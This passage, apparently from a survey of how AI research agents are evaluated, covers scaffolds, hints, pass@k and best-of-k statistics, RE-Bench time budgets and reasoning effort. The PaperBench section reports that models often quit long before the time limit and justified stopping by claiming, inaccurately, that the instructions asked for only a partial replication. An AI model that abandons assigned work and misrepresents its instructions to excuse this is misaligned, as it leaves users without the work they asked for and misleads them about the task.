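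Hardware accounts for a good part of the full AIRA2 system's lead. With one GPU, AIRA2 scores 56.8, well above the first AIRA scaffold running the same model (39.5) but below MARS (60.4).

Newer scaffolds change even more parts at once. *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lets branches of the search borrow from one another, adds a memory of past attempts and separates planning from coding. Its medal rate on MLE-bench is 65.3% in 12 hours. *ScienceFlow* (Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, 2026) reports 70.2% in 24 hours for a scaffold that saves whole working directories and can return to any of them. These totals measure each scaffold as a whole, so they don't show which parts raised the score.

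### When simple search is enough

MLE-bench agents normally write a program from scratch. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, studied agents that improve existing research code, with 18 tasks in areas such as privacy, fairness and continual learning. They gave six agents the same model (GPT-5.4), code editor and system for running experiments, so that only the strategy differed. Each agent had three runs per task, with 100 experiments per run. For a metric where higher is better, the score is

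max(0, (agent's result − baseline) / |best possible result − worst possible result|).

The last column of the table leaves out one privacy task, for reasons that follow.

| Agent | Strategy | Mean score | Without the privacy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages | 0.193 | 0.176 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy hill-climbing | 0.192 | 0.169 |
| AIDE | Greedy tree search with debugging | 0.178 | 0.157 |
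| OpenEvolve | Evolution | 0.151 | 0.158 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate chains of attempts | 0.132 | 0.140 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 0.139 |

Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a very simple search. It makes a change, keeps it if the validation score improves and otherwise undoes it. Yet it scores almost the same as the most elaborate agent in the study.

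The order below the top two is less certain. On the privacy task, the top three agents scored between 0.48 and 0.58 and the other three at most 0.03. If that task is excluded, OpenEvolve matches AIDE and the scores of all six agents are closer together. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, notes that the margins between the leading agents are small compared with the variation between seeds. In that comparison, a version of AIDE improved by human developers scored above all six.

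Zou and colleagues explain the near-tie by how often a small change to the code helps. A hill-climber does well where improvements are dense, because it finds them quickly and spends no effort on uncertain changes. Where they are sparse, it gets stuck because it discards every change that doesn't help immediately, including those that would have led to an improvement after a second step. A search with several open branches can keep such changes for later steps. When they divided the tasks by density, Autoresearch came first on the dense ones and sixth on the sparse ones.

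They then built AdaptiveSearch, which searches greedily until progress stalls and then explores several branches. It scored 0.208, higher than any of the six. This fits the explanation, but the evidence is preliminary because they designed the agent after seeing the earlier results and tested it on the same 18 tasks. Its lead over The AI Scientist v2 is also only 0.015.

AIRA's last place is surprising because its operators clearly beat AIDE's on MLE-bench. The shared editor may partly explain this. Zou and colleagues replaced each agent's own editor with it and removed some supporting parts, and they warn that these changes may understate what the agents can do. AIRA's prompts for varied first drafts may also matter less when the agent starts from code that already works.

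### Does it help to try diverse ideas?

If an agent's first drafts all resemble one another, they may all fail for the same reason. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, looked for this effect in 11,000 MLE-bench trajectories from six models. They recorded which type of ML model the agent planned to train in each of its first drafts, up to five per competition, and measured diversity as the entropy

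H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of drafts that use type i. Entropy is zero if every draft uses the same type and grows as the drafts spread over more types. Its correlation with the medal rate was 0.57.

The correlation alone is weak evidence that diversity raises scores. The agents fell into two groups, with o3 and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models high on both diversity and medals and three weaker models low on both. Stronger models may simply have more ideas and also write better code. The diversity measure must also combine drafts from many competitions, because five drafts can have an entropy of at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, and the reported values run from roughly 2.5 to 4.5. An agent that always uses image networks for pictures and decision trees for tables would therefore look diverse without ever trying two ideas on one problem. Counting distinct types within each competition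 avoids this problem, and the stronger group was also higher on that count, by 3.5 to 2.8.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues ran an experiment on two AIRA agents, both using DeepSeek-R1. They replaced the prompts that encourage varied ideas with instructions to propose similar ones. On the 22 easiest competitions, the medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with greedy search and from 47.0% to 38.6% with Monte Carlo search.

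About half of this loss came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. The agents with similar ideas kept trying to use T5, a language model, and running out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other drafts to fall back on. Variety helped largely by giving the agent alternatives when it couldn't implement an idea.

A side experiment suggests that agents vary what they try without much encouragement. Audran-Reiss and colleagues removed the mechanisms for diversity and then changed the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. The medal rate stayed between 44% and 46% at every temperature, about the same as with the mechanisms in place. If so, asking an agent for variety adds little, even though telling it to repeat itself does harm. The advantage of AIRA's operators over AIDE's then probably comes from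 something else, such as the longer reasoning.

Zou and colleagues found no link between code diversity and performance in FML-bench. They measured diversity by turning the code after each successful experiment into a list of numbers that represents its structure, grouping similar versions, and dividing the number of groups by the number of successful experiments. The rank correlation between diversity and the final score was 0.012. How far an agent moved from the original code had a weak positive correlation with the score (0.115), and spreading the search over many directions had a weak negative one (−0.140).

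The two results conflict less than they seem to. Audran-Reiss and colleagues measured plans at the start of a run, while Zou and colleagues measured code over the whole run, where many groups may just mean that an agent never settled on anything. The FML-bench correlation also pools all 18 tasks, whose average scores range from about 0.01 to 0.89, and such large differences between tasks could easily hide a modest benefit within each one. And an FML-bench agent starts with working code, so it has less need for diversity to protect against complete failure. To test whether diversity has any other value, an experiment would have to deliberately vary it in agents that start from working code.

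## What do instructions and hints add?

AIRA's operators differed from AIDE's largely in their prompts, but they also changed what the agent remembered. Other experiments come closer to changing only the prompt, keeping the model, hardware and time limit the same. The prompt may include instructions about how to work, such as to keep going until time runs out, or hints about the solution. If an instruction raises the score, the model probably had more ability than the earlier test revealed, whereas a hint may simply have made the task easier.

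### The same models under two prompts

Starace and colleagues tested three models on PaperBench with two versions of a simple tool-using scaffold. In BasicAgent, the model can end its attempt by calling an "end task" tool. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped well before the 12-hour limit, as agents on PostTrainBench also do. The models' outputs usually justified stopping with the claim that the instructions asked for only a partial replication.

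IterativeAgent has no such tool, so the model has to work for the full time. It also keeps prompting the model to take only the next step towards replicating the paper. The table gives average replication scores in percent, with standard errors.

| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2 ± 0.3 | 24.4 ± 0.7 | +11.2 |
| o3-mini | 2.6 ± 0.2 | 8.5 ± 0.8 | +5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 ± 0.8 | 16.1 ± 0.1 | −4.9 |

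Claude scores 7.8 points higher than o1 in BasicAgent and 8.3 points lower in IterativeAgent. The pattern is fairly consistent across papers. From BasicAgent to IterativeAgent, o1's average rose on all 20 papers, while Claude's fell on 14. The size of Claude's drop is less clear, because its paper-by-paper results in BasicAgent average 19.8%, which would make the drop a little under four points.

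IterativeAgent was meant to keep models from stopping early, which Claude rarely did, so Claude had little to gain from losing the tool. The new prompts may also have disrupted a way of working that already suited it. Starace and colleagues suspect that Claude would overtake o1 again if they removed the tool but kept BasicAgent's prompt. They did not test that version, so nobody knows how much of the effect comes from the wording. The two system prompts overlap, since BasicAgent's already asks the model to work "bit by bit" and to continue until the time limit.

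The change improved o1's score almost entirely by getting it to write more code. o1 met 43.3% of the requirements for code development, up from 19.5%, but its score for running that code successfully fell from 5.7% to 4.5%, and it matched none of the papers' results with either agent.

Giving every model the same prompt therefore favors some models over others. Using only IterativeAgent would have understated Claude's score by about five points, and using only BasicAgent would have understated o1's by eleven. When each model uses the better of the two, o1 leads by 3.4 points.

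### When the agent already has the idea

A low score on a research task could mean that the agent had no good idea or that it couldn't implement one. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *MLRC-BENCH*, tried to separate these by giving agents ideas. Their benchmark consists of seven research competitions from ML conferences, scored by

100 × (agent's result − baseline) / (best human result − baseline).

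GPT-4o ran in the MLAB scaffold without a suggested idea, with an idea generated by another agent based on o1, or with a human idea from a leading paper or competition entry. Each configuration had eight trials per task, and only the best one counted. Since the averages depend heavily on two tasks, the table also shows the averages without those tasks.

| Idea supplied | All seven tasks | Without rainfall prediction | Also without machine unlearning |
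|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | −1.6 | 1.7 |
| From an AI | 7.1 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| From humans | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Each column has a different winner, so the averages can't show which kind of idea is best. On rainfall prediction, GPT-4o scored 47.5 without an idea and only 12.3 with a human one. Zhang and colleagues think it did well alone because similar solutions are easy to find online. The human idea may have led it away from a familiar method to one it couldn't build.

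Human ideas did raise the chance that at least one of several attempts would close 5% or more of the gap to the best human. Good ideas seem to make a modest success more likely, but they don't make the agent good at implementing them. Coding was clearly a weakness in this scaffold. Even Gemini-exp-1206, the best model in the study, fixed only 17.2% of the errors it hit when running its code.

More detailed hints can do more. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, used a public contest to train a small language model, GPT-2, as fast as possible. In each of 19 tasks, the agent receives the program behind one record and tries to match the next. The score is the share of the human speedup that it recovers,

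(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record).

If humans cut the time from ten minutes to eight and the agent reaches nine, it scores 0.5.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 0.20 of the speedup on average. With pseudocode of the human change, o3-mini recovered between 0.40 and 0.43, depending on how the scaffold searched. It recovered only 0.16 to 0.26 with a prose description and 0.12 to 0.25 with a short imitation of a research paper. The pseudocode probably helped most because it left the least to work out. Even so, o3-mini's best result with any combination of hints was 0.46.

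Hints can also lower scores. DeepSeek-R1 generally scored lower with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs. One record relied on FlexAttention, a software module that may have been too new to be in the models' training data. When Zhao and colleagues added documentation and examples for it, o3-mini's score on that record fell from 0.10 to 0.06.

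Other benchmarks show the same difficulty with implementation. *ResearchGym* (2026) gave agents the core idea of a published method, without code or settings. In one task, the idea was to generate artificial training experience for a reinforcement learning agent. The research agent described the method correctly in its plan, but its generator never produced any data. In *InnovatorBench* (2025), giving agents a full reference solution raised their scores for designing loss functions and rewards, where much of the work is finding an approach. It lowered their scores for building and filtering datasets, where they tried to copy the solution exactly and failed at the coding.

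Most of these results come from 2024 and 2025 models. Newer models write better code, so a good idea may well help them more.

### Instructions to explore

Instructions can also push an agent to look for better ideas itself. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code, chose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for a model that answers questions about images. A fixed program trained the model on them and returned its average score on eight benchmarks. The agent could repeat this ten times per session, and its best score counted. Randomly chosen examples average 31.9, and training on the whole pool gives 37.1.

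The open prompt stated the goal and the steps of the loop but recommended no method. Given this prompt, the agent mostly adjusted how many examples it took from each source. Kang and colleagues then compared four additions. Two were optional aids: a list of strategies, such as removing duplicates or balancing difficulty, and a library of paper summaries. The other two were rules for every iteration. One required the agent to cite evidence and write down a hypothesis before making a change, and the other to adapt a specific published method.

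| Addition to the prompt | Moves to a new family of methods (%) | Mean score ± standard deviation | Best session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 33.7 ± 0.3 | 34.0 |
| List of strategies | 43 | 33.8 ± 0.1 | 34.0 |
| Optional paper summaries | 38 | 33.6 ± 0.1 | 33.7 |
| Required evidence and hypothesis | 34 | 32.9 ± 0.3 | 33.3 |
| Required adaptation of a paper | 67 | 34.0 ± 0.8 | 34.9 |

The list made the agent change its approach more often but didn't reliably improve the result. Kang and colleagues report that the agent mentioned more ambitious methods in its plans but still tended to carry out the easiest version, such as a new quota or a length filter. As intended, the rule about evidence raised the share of iterations that cited concrete evidence, from 57% to 91%, but the scores fell.

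In the session that produced the 34.9, the agent's first five adaptations all scored below the session's random baseline of 32.2. The sixth selected the examples on which the model made the largest errors before training, and scored 33.7. The ninth did the same but left out the 5% with the most suspect answers, and scored 34.9. An agent that was free to go back to adjusting quotas might never have reached that score.

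This is a best case, however. The mean score with required adaptation is only 0.3 points above the mean with the open prompt, and the sessions varied by more than that. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 34.2 with the open prompt. The agent also sees its benchmark scores as it works, so the best score from ten iterations is partly luck. Required adaptation also did better with OpenAI's Codex agent, scoring 34.3, compared with 33.5 for the open prompt and 33.0 for required evidence. But the adaptation prompt also banned a list of easy tricks and made the agent rotate between categories of methods, so the gain may not come entirely from the papers.

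### Where eliciting ends and helping begins

Kang and colleagues distinguish between discovering a method and executing one. A hint that names the method turns a test of discovery into a test of execution. In S(model, scaffold, budget, environment), an instruction to keep working changes the scaffold, while a hint that contains the answer changes the task, which is part of the environment. The scores with and without such a hint are for different tasks, so the rise between them is not an elicitation gap.

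Hints vary in how much they reveal. *InquiTree* (2026) tests whether agents can choose the next study in a line of research. After each wrong choice, the agent gets a more specific hint, up to four per step. The fourth hint names the intended step, so success after it shows only that the agent can follow directions.

A useful test of a prompt is whether a user without the answer could write it. The results for the experiments above are as follows.

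| What the agent received | Could a user without the answer write it? |
|---|---|
| Reminders to take only the next step | Yes, for any paper |
| A list of data strategies | Yes, with general knowledge of the field |
| An order to adapt published methods | Yes, if the library wasn't built around methods known to win |
| Documentation for FlexAttention | No. It is public, but picking it requires knowing what the record used |
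| Ideas from leading competition entries | No |
| Pseudocode of the next record | No |

A prompt that fails this test can raise a score substantially. In *Memphis* (2026), an experiment outside ML research, an agent has to get lamps built in a simulation. A hint about where to buy parts, who can wire them and which stands work raised one model's average from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps. An earlier agent had to find out much of this for itself, so the hint removed a large part of the task.

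How to judge a result obtained with hints depends on which user the evaluator has in mind. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) asked agents to measure a material's thermal properties with a simulator that sometimes lacked relevant physics. Asking the agents for wider error ranges did not help. Giving them a strategy improved a score for the accuracy and width of those ranges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5, although the share of ranges containing the true value barely changed. One strategy that works is to run experiments in which the flawed simulator is still accurate, for instance by heating the sample gently. An experienced physicist could suggest that without knowing the answer, but most other people couldn't. Evaluators should therefore say whose knowledge they assume, for example a competent ML engineer's who has not seen the solution.

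Even a generally worded prompt can leak information about the test tasks if someone chose it by its results on them. A person who tries fifty prompts on the test tasks and keeps the best has used grades that an ordinary user would not have. Developing the prompt on separate practice tasks avoids this. Starace and colleagues adjusted BasicAgent's prompt after trials on a few of PaperBench's own papers, but the prompt's advice is so general that the leak is probably small.

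There is also a way to measure how heavily a success depends on a hint. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is about training models rather than testing them, defines hint reliance as

ρ = ln(p_h / p) + D.

Here p_h and p are the chances of success with and without the hint, and D measures how much the hint changes the kinds of successful solution the model produces. Because D is never negative, p ≥ p_h · e^(−ρ). If a model succeeds 60% of the time with a hint and ρ is 0.5, it must succeed at least 36% of the time without it. A high ρ doesn't prove that the hint gave away the answer, because a plain instruction not to stop early could also have a high ρ if the model almost never works long enough without it.

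Giving an agent the answer is still useful for finding out why it fails. In ResearchGym, the agent with the empty data generator had the right idea and understood it, so better prompts for coming up with ideas would not have fixed that run.

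## What do repeated attempts add?

Running an agent several times on the same task can show more of what it can do, even without new instructions or hints. Runs of the same set-up vary, so an agent that fails once may succeed on the next try. How much repeated attempts add depends on how often the agent produces a good one and whether it can tell which ones are good.

### The chance of at least one success

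pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. For one task, therefore,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and a benchmark's pass@k is the average over its tasks.

Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators run the agent n times and count the successes, c. It is tempting to put c/n into the formula in place of p, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that the result is biased. They used an unbiased estimator instead,

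1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only failures. If an agent succeeds in two of eight runs, for example, there are 70 possible groups of four runs, and 15 of them contain no success. The estimate of pass@4 is then 1 − 15/70, or 0.79, whereas putting 2/8 into the simple formula gives 0.68. The simple formula comes out too low on average because its curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p adds less than underestimating it by the same amount takes away.

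### Why an average score can't predict pass@k

Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and an agent succeeds at one with probability 0.50 and at the other with probability 0.02. Its average score is 0.26. With eight attempts at each task, it has a 0.996 chance of solving the first at least once and a 0.15 chance of solving the second, so its pass@8 is about 0.57. An agent that succeeds at each task with probability 0.26 has the same average score, but its pass@8 is 0.91.

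That 0.91 is the highest pass@8 possible with a single-attempt average of 0.26. The lowest is 0.26, which occurs when an agent always solves 26% of the tasks and never solves the others. Agents with the same single-attempt average can therefore have very different pass@8 scores.

Repeated attempts can even change which of two agents scores higher. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example in which one agent has success rates of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9 on three problems, and another has rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. With one attempt per problem, the first agent averages 53% and the second 13%. With 20 attempts, the second leads by 84% to 67%, because the first still almost never solves its hardest problem.

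With many attempts, the result depends almost entirely on the tasks where success is rare, which are also the hardest to measure. An agent that fails all 16 of its runs on a task could still have a success rate as high as 17% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), which would give it a 78% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by spending extra runs on the hardest problems, because whether an easy problem has a success rate of 25% or 75% makes almost no difference to pass@k when k is large.

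Further training can also improve a model's results on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves within 256 attempts. For this reason, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), which is about reasoning problems rather than ML research, recommends reporting pass@k for values of k from 1 to 256.

### Medals in eight attempts

In 2024, Chan and colleagues used the AIDE scaffold to run o1-preview 16 times and GPT-4o 36 times on the MLE-bench competitions. o1-preview's medal rate rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o's rose from 8.7% with one attempt to 17.0% with six, about the same as o1-preview's rate with one.

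These gains are large, but they would have been much larger if all the competitions had been equally hard for the agents. An average medal rate of 16.9% would have risen to 77% with eight attempts, and GPT-4o's 8.7% to 42% with six. The agents must have won most of their medals in a minority of competitions and almost none in many others.

However, an agent could not have reached 34.1% just by submitting repeatedly, because MLE-bench agents can check whether a submission file is valid but don't learn its score. An agent with eight finished entries has to guess which is best, while pass@8 counts a medal if any of the eight would have won one. The human entrants had an advantage, since Kaggle often lets people make up to five submissions a day and see their scores on a public leaderboard.

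### Choosing among the attempts

Best-of-k means running k attempts and keeping the one that a stated selection rule ranks highest. With pass-or-fail grades and a perfect selection rule, its success rate is pass@k. With a continuous score, the gain depends on how much the attempts vary. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

expected best score = μ + σ · m_k,

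where m_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It grows slowly, from 1.42 at eight attempts to only 1.77 at sixteen.

An agent that can't see its true score has to rank its attempts by something else, usually a validation score. Let r be the correlation between validation scores and true scores across attempts, and suppose the two are jointly normal. The true score then consists of a part that the validation score predicts and a remainder unrelated to it. Picking the highest validation score selects only for the predictable part, and the remainder averages out to zero. The expected result is

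expected score of the chosen attempt = μ + r · σ · m_k.

The table gives the gain over a single attempt in standard deviations.

| Attempts | Perfect selection | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.03 |

With r = 0.5, an agent needs 32 attempts to gain as much as it would from four with perfect selection. If attempts average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, the best of eight averages 74.2, but the one an agent chooses with r = 0.5 averages 67.1.

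The difference was already large in Chen, Tworek and colleagues' experiments on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. One of their models solved 37.7% of the problems with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of them. When the researchers picked the one sample of the 100 whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model, 44.5% were correct, which is about a sixth of the possible gain.

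Modern agents on MLE-bench are much better at choosing which attempt to submit, but they still don't always pick the best one. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) gave the open-weight model GLM 5.2 a total of 24 hours on each of 29 competitions. In one version, the model worked in independent sessions of up to six hours and submitted the result with the highest validation score. In another, it worked in one continuous session, with a few tools for tracking time, jobs and submissions.

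The independent sessions' chosen submissions ranked 6.8 percentile points below their best ones, measured against the human entrants. For the continuous session, the gap was 1.9 points. The continuous session's chosen submissions ranked 5.1 points higher than those of the independent sessions (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.0), and the share of competitions in which it won a medal was 11.9 percentage points higher.

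Adding each method's loss back to its score puts their best submissions within about 0.1 points of each other, so the continuous session's higher percentile rank seems to come almost entirely from choosing better among its submissions. Brilliantov and colleagues think this is because it can reuse the same validation procedure, which keeps its scores comparable. Independent sessions can each build their own procedure, which brings back the inconsistent grading that seems to have misled the search in AIDE.

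They also ran three continuous sessions at once on the same machine in 14 competitions. The best submission's average percentile rose from 69.3 to 71.8, while the chosen submission's rose only from 66.5 to 67.8, and its medal rate fell from 55.7% to 52.4%. These differences are within the noise. When the three agents could also message one another, the chosen submission's percentile fell to 58.9, although the best submission's was still 68.6.

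Published medal rates also depend on how the final result is selected. *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Praxist won medals in 60 of MLE-bench's 75 competitions, or 80.0%. Praxist runs several agents in parallel over successive generations and selects its final result by an external evaluator's score. If that evaluator has access to the test answers, the 80.0% is closer to a pass@k figure than to the medal rate of an agent that has to choose without them.

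### How RE-Bench divides its time

On most RE-Bench tasks, an agent can see its actual score while it works, so it can identify its best attempt. The benchmark therefore compares humans and agents by total time, and a fixed total can consist of one long run or many short ones.

In *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), METR scored a one-hour budget by taking the better of two 30-minute runs on each task. It took the best of four runs for two hours, the best of eight for four hours, and so on. Each run started from scratch.

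Neev Parikh, who worked on RE-Bench, said in a December 2024 podcast interview (The Cognitive Revolution, *Can AIs do AI R&D?*) that splitting an eight-hour budget into shorter runs worked much better than one eight-hour run for all the models tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), in the general-purpose Modular scaffold, did best with 30-minute runs, so the budget allowed sixteen attempts. o1-preview, in AIDE, did best with two-hour runs, which allowed four.

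The agents made progress almost immediately but tended to get stuck later. Parikh thought the main cause was poor long-range planning rather than a lack of room in the context window. A fresh start gives an agent a chance to begin in a better direction, though it doesn't improve the agent's planning.

METR treated the human results the same way. Each expert worked for at most eight hours, so a 16-hour human score is the better of two different people's attempts. The researchers repeatedly drew the required number of attempts from those available, kept the best of each draw and averaged those best scores.

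*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the 2024 paper, reports that the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts when both had two hours in total. With eight hours, humans were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Humans need time to understand a task, but they gained more than the agents from additional hours.

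The agents kept improving with more time, however. According to Parikh, the best agent averaged about 0.6 with 64 hours, close to the 0.64 that METR gives for human experts after eight hours. More attempts could also make up for a weaker model. METR found that DeepSeek-V3 with 16 hours, or 32 attempts, scored about as well as o1 with one hour.

### The plateau that didn't come

In a 2026 blog post, *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (joelbkr), people who worked on RE-Bench recall being confident that the tasks were far too hard for the models of the time. When the first results showed steady improvement with more samples, they expected the curve to level off soon. It perhaps did so slightly between 12 and 20 samples, but as they collected more data, the expected levelling off never quite appeared.

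Such a curve is least reliable at its right-hand end. An estimate of the best of 20 from only 20 runs depends entirely on the single best run. Chan and colleagues avoided this problem on MLE-bench by reporting pass@k only for k up to half their number of runs.

The lack of a plateau is still surprising if the scores are normally distributed. The first doubling of the number of attempts would then add 0.56 standard deviations to the expected best score and the fifth would add 0.30, so the curve should flatten gently even on an axis where each step doubles the budget, as in RE-Bench's main graph. A straight line on that axis suggests that very good runs are more common than a normal distribution implies. It could also come from averaging over tasks, if some improve after a few attempts and others only after many.

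A reader of the post objected that returns to methods like best-of-k are logarithmic at best, and probably somewhat worse. This is compatible with a straight line on a doubling axis, where each equal gain in score takes twice as many attempts as the one before. Even without a plateau, further gains can therefore require many more attempts. The post also acknowledges that a single attempt typically levels off over time, but the best score kept rising as the number of attempts grew.

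Repeated attempts can add less on these tasks for recent models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which converts METR's run logs into passes and failures, lists success rates of 0.30 for GPT-5, 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.97 for Claude Opus 4.6. At 0.97, pass@k can hardly rise further, although the underlying continuous score still might.

### Is best-of-k a fair measure?

When an agent can see its score, anyone can turn best-of-k into an ordinary scaffold. As joelbkr points out, a simple program could run the attempts one after another and submit the one with the highest score. The best score from sixteen attempts is then a legitimate result for a different scaffold in S(model, scaffold, budget, environment), rather than just credit for luck, provided that the budget includes all sixteen attempts.

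pass@8 on MLE-bench doesn't meet this condition. To match it reliably, an agent would need oracle feedback, meaning that the environment tells it during the run whether a submission is correct. That would change the environment as well as the scaffold. pass@8 still shows that the model can produce a medal-winning program, which matters when estimating what it could do for a user who has some other way to check the results. It overstates what the agent could deliver by itself.

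Even when attempts have a visible score, best-of-k can reward luck. In its DeepSeek-V3 evaluation, METR left out one of the seven RE-Bench tasks, a small scaling-law experiment in which models often did well by picking lucky numbers. METR thought best-of-k gave models an unfair advantage on this task, because they wouldn't have tried different numbers on their own. If a guess has a one-in-ten chance of being good, sixteen guesses include at least one good one 81% of the time, even if the model has learned nothing from its experiments.

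Best-of-k also only works if the agent can start the task again. Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that RE-Bench tasks suit the method because each is self-contained and easy to reset, and that the method would fail completely where an agent has only one chance or an action is hard to reverse. An AI company can repeat a small experiment sixteen times, but not a training run that takes most of its computing power. Where no true score is available, an agent would have to write its own tests or estimate its progress, so some of the gain would again be lost to imperfect selection.

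The comparison with humans favors the agent in some ways and the humans in others. Eight attempts of eight hours each use eight times as many GPU hours as one human attempt, so an agent's 64-hour score doesn't show parity with a person who has worked for eight. A person with 64 hours would also remember what went wrong on the first day and build on it, so the best score from eight separate people doesn't show what one person could do in that time. Taking the best of several people also tends to pick out the most skilled one, whereas repeated runs of an agent all use the same model.

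Best-of-k can understate what a model could do with the same budget. Parikh called it inefficient because each attempt starts without any information from earlier ones. The sampling settings may also suit single attempts better than repeated ones. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that the best temperature for one small model on HumanEval was 0.2 for one sample but 0.8 for 100, where more varied answers help. METR found no significant effect of temperature in small trials with DeepSeek-V3 on RE-Bench, so temperature may matter less for long research tasks.

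Models from 2024 did better with many short attempts partly because they made poor use of long ones. In Brilliantov and colleagues' experiment, GLM 5.2 did better with one continuous session than with independent sessions in the same 24 hours. Evaluators can therefore no longer assume that restarting is the best use of an agent's time, although the experiment doesn't directly reverse the RE-Bench result because the tests are different.

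## What does longer reasoning add?

An agent can also use more computation within a single attempt by thinking longer before it acts. An early comparison suggested that this could help a lot. In Chan and colleagues' 2024 AIDE runs on MLE-bench, o1-preview had a medal rate of 16.9%, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o.

o1-preview was one of the first reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes the process as x → z → y, where x is the prompt, z the thinking and y the answer. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to maximise the expected reward, E[R(x, y)]. The reward depends on the answer and not on the thinking, so the model learns whatever ways of thinking tend to produce good answers. GPT-4o had no training of this kind and starts its answer straight away.

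Comparing o1-preview with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of thinking, because the two models were also trained differently. o1-preview made valid submissions 1.5 times as often as GPT-4o (82.8% of attempts against 54.9%), and its valid submissions won medals 1.3 times as often. It may have avoided errors by thinking each program through, or its training may have made it a better programmer. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to run the same weights with different amounts of thinking.

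### What the effort setting changes

Most developers now offer a reasoning effort setting. Anthropic's newest models no longer accept a manual limit on thinking tokens, so users choose an effort level instead. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort, almost always thinks at high effort, and thinks with no constraint on depth at max effort.

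Reasoning effort levels have no common scale. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks the levels within a single agent and doesn't compare them across developers. Anthropic's default is medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and high for most of its other models, so a test that leaves every model at its default doesn't hold effort constant, even among one company's models.

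An agent can think before each action, but thinking only reworks information the model already has, while acting can bring in new information. A model could reason at length about whether a lower learning rate would help, but a ten-minute training run might settle the question. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) found that, on tasks outside ML research, agents with a fixed token budget did better when they took more steps than when they thought longer at each step.

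The effort setting affects tool calls as well as thinking, so it doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured this in software engineering in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, it made an average of 14.7 model calls at low effort and 28.4 at extra-high. Less thinking can also lead to more actions. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made 5.4 calls per task at low effort and 21.5 with thinking switched off, which cost 4.6 times as much.

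### Thinking about which experiment to run

TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn, released October 2026) can show how thinking affects research decisions in particular, because the model under test (the Researcher) only designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate agent (the Coder), which is always Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiments on one H100. One monitor rejects the Researcher's experiment descriptions if they are so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions itself, and another blocks the Coder's reports if they contain research advice.

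At least two human experts attempted each of the eight tasks, 24 in all, with the same limit of 40 GPU hours as the models. The main score compares a model with the best of them,

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours to reach a score / model's GPU hours to reach it,

where the score is the final result of whichever run ended lower. That run counts as having used all 40 hours. If a model finishes at a score that the expert had reached after 10 hours, for example, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The published figure is a geometric mean over runs and tasks, and for some models it involves a comparison with another model as an intermediate step.

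Claude Opus 5.0 improved with each increase in effort. The last column of the table gives its final score on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

| Effort | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.58 (0.39 to 0.93) | 0.92 |
| Medium | 0.97 (0.58 to 1.81) | 1.07 |
| Max | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |

The multiplier more than doubled from the low to the max reasoning setting, while the final score rose by about a fifth. Longer reasoning seems to have reduced the compute the model needed for good results more than it improved the final results. The intervals overlap, but most of their width comes from differences between tasks, which are common to all three settings.

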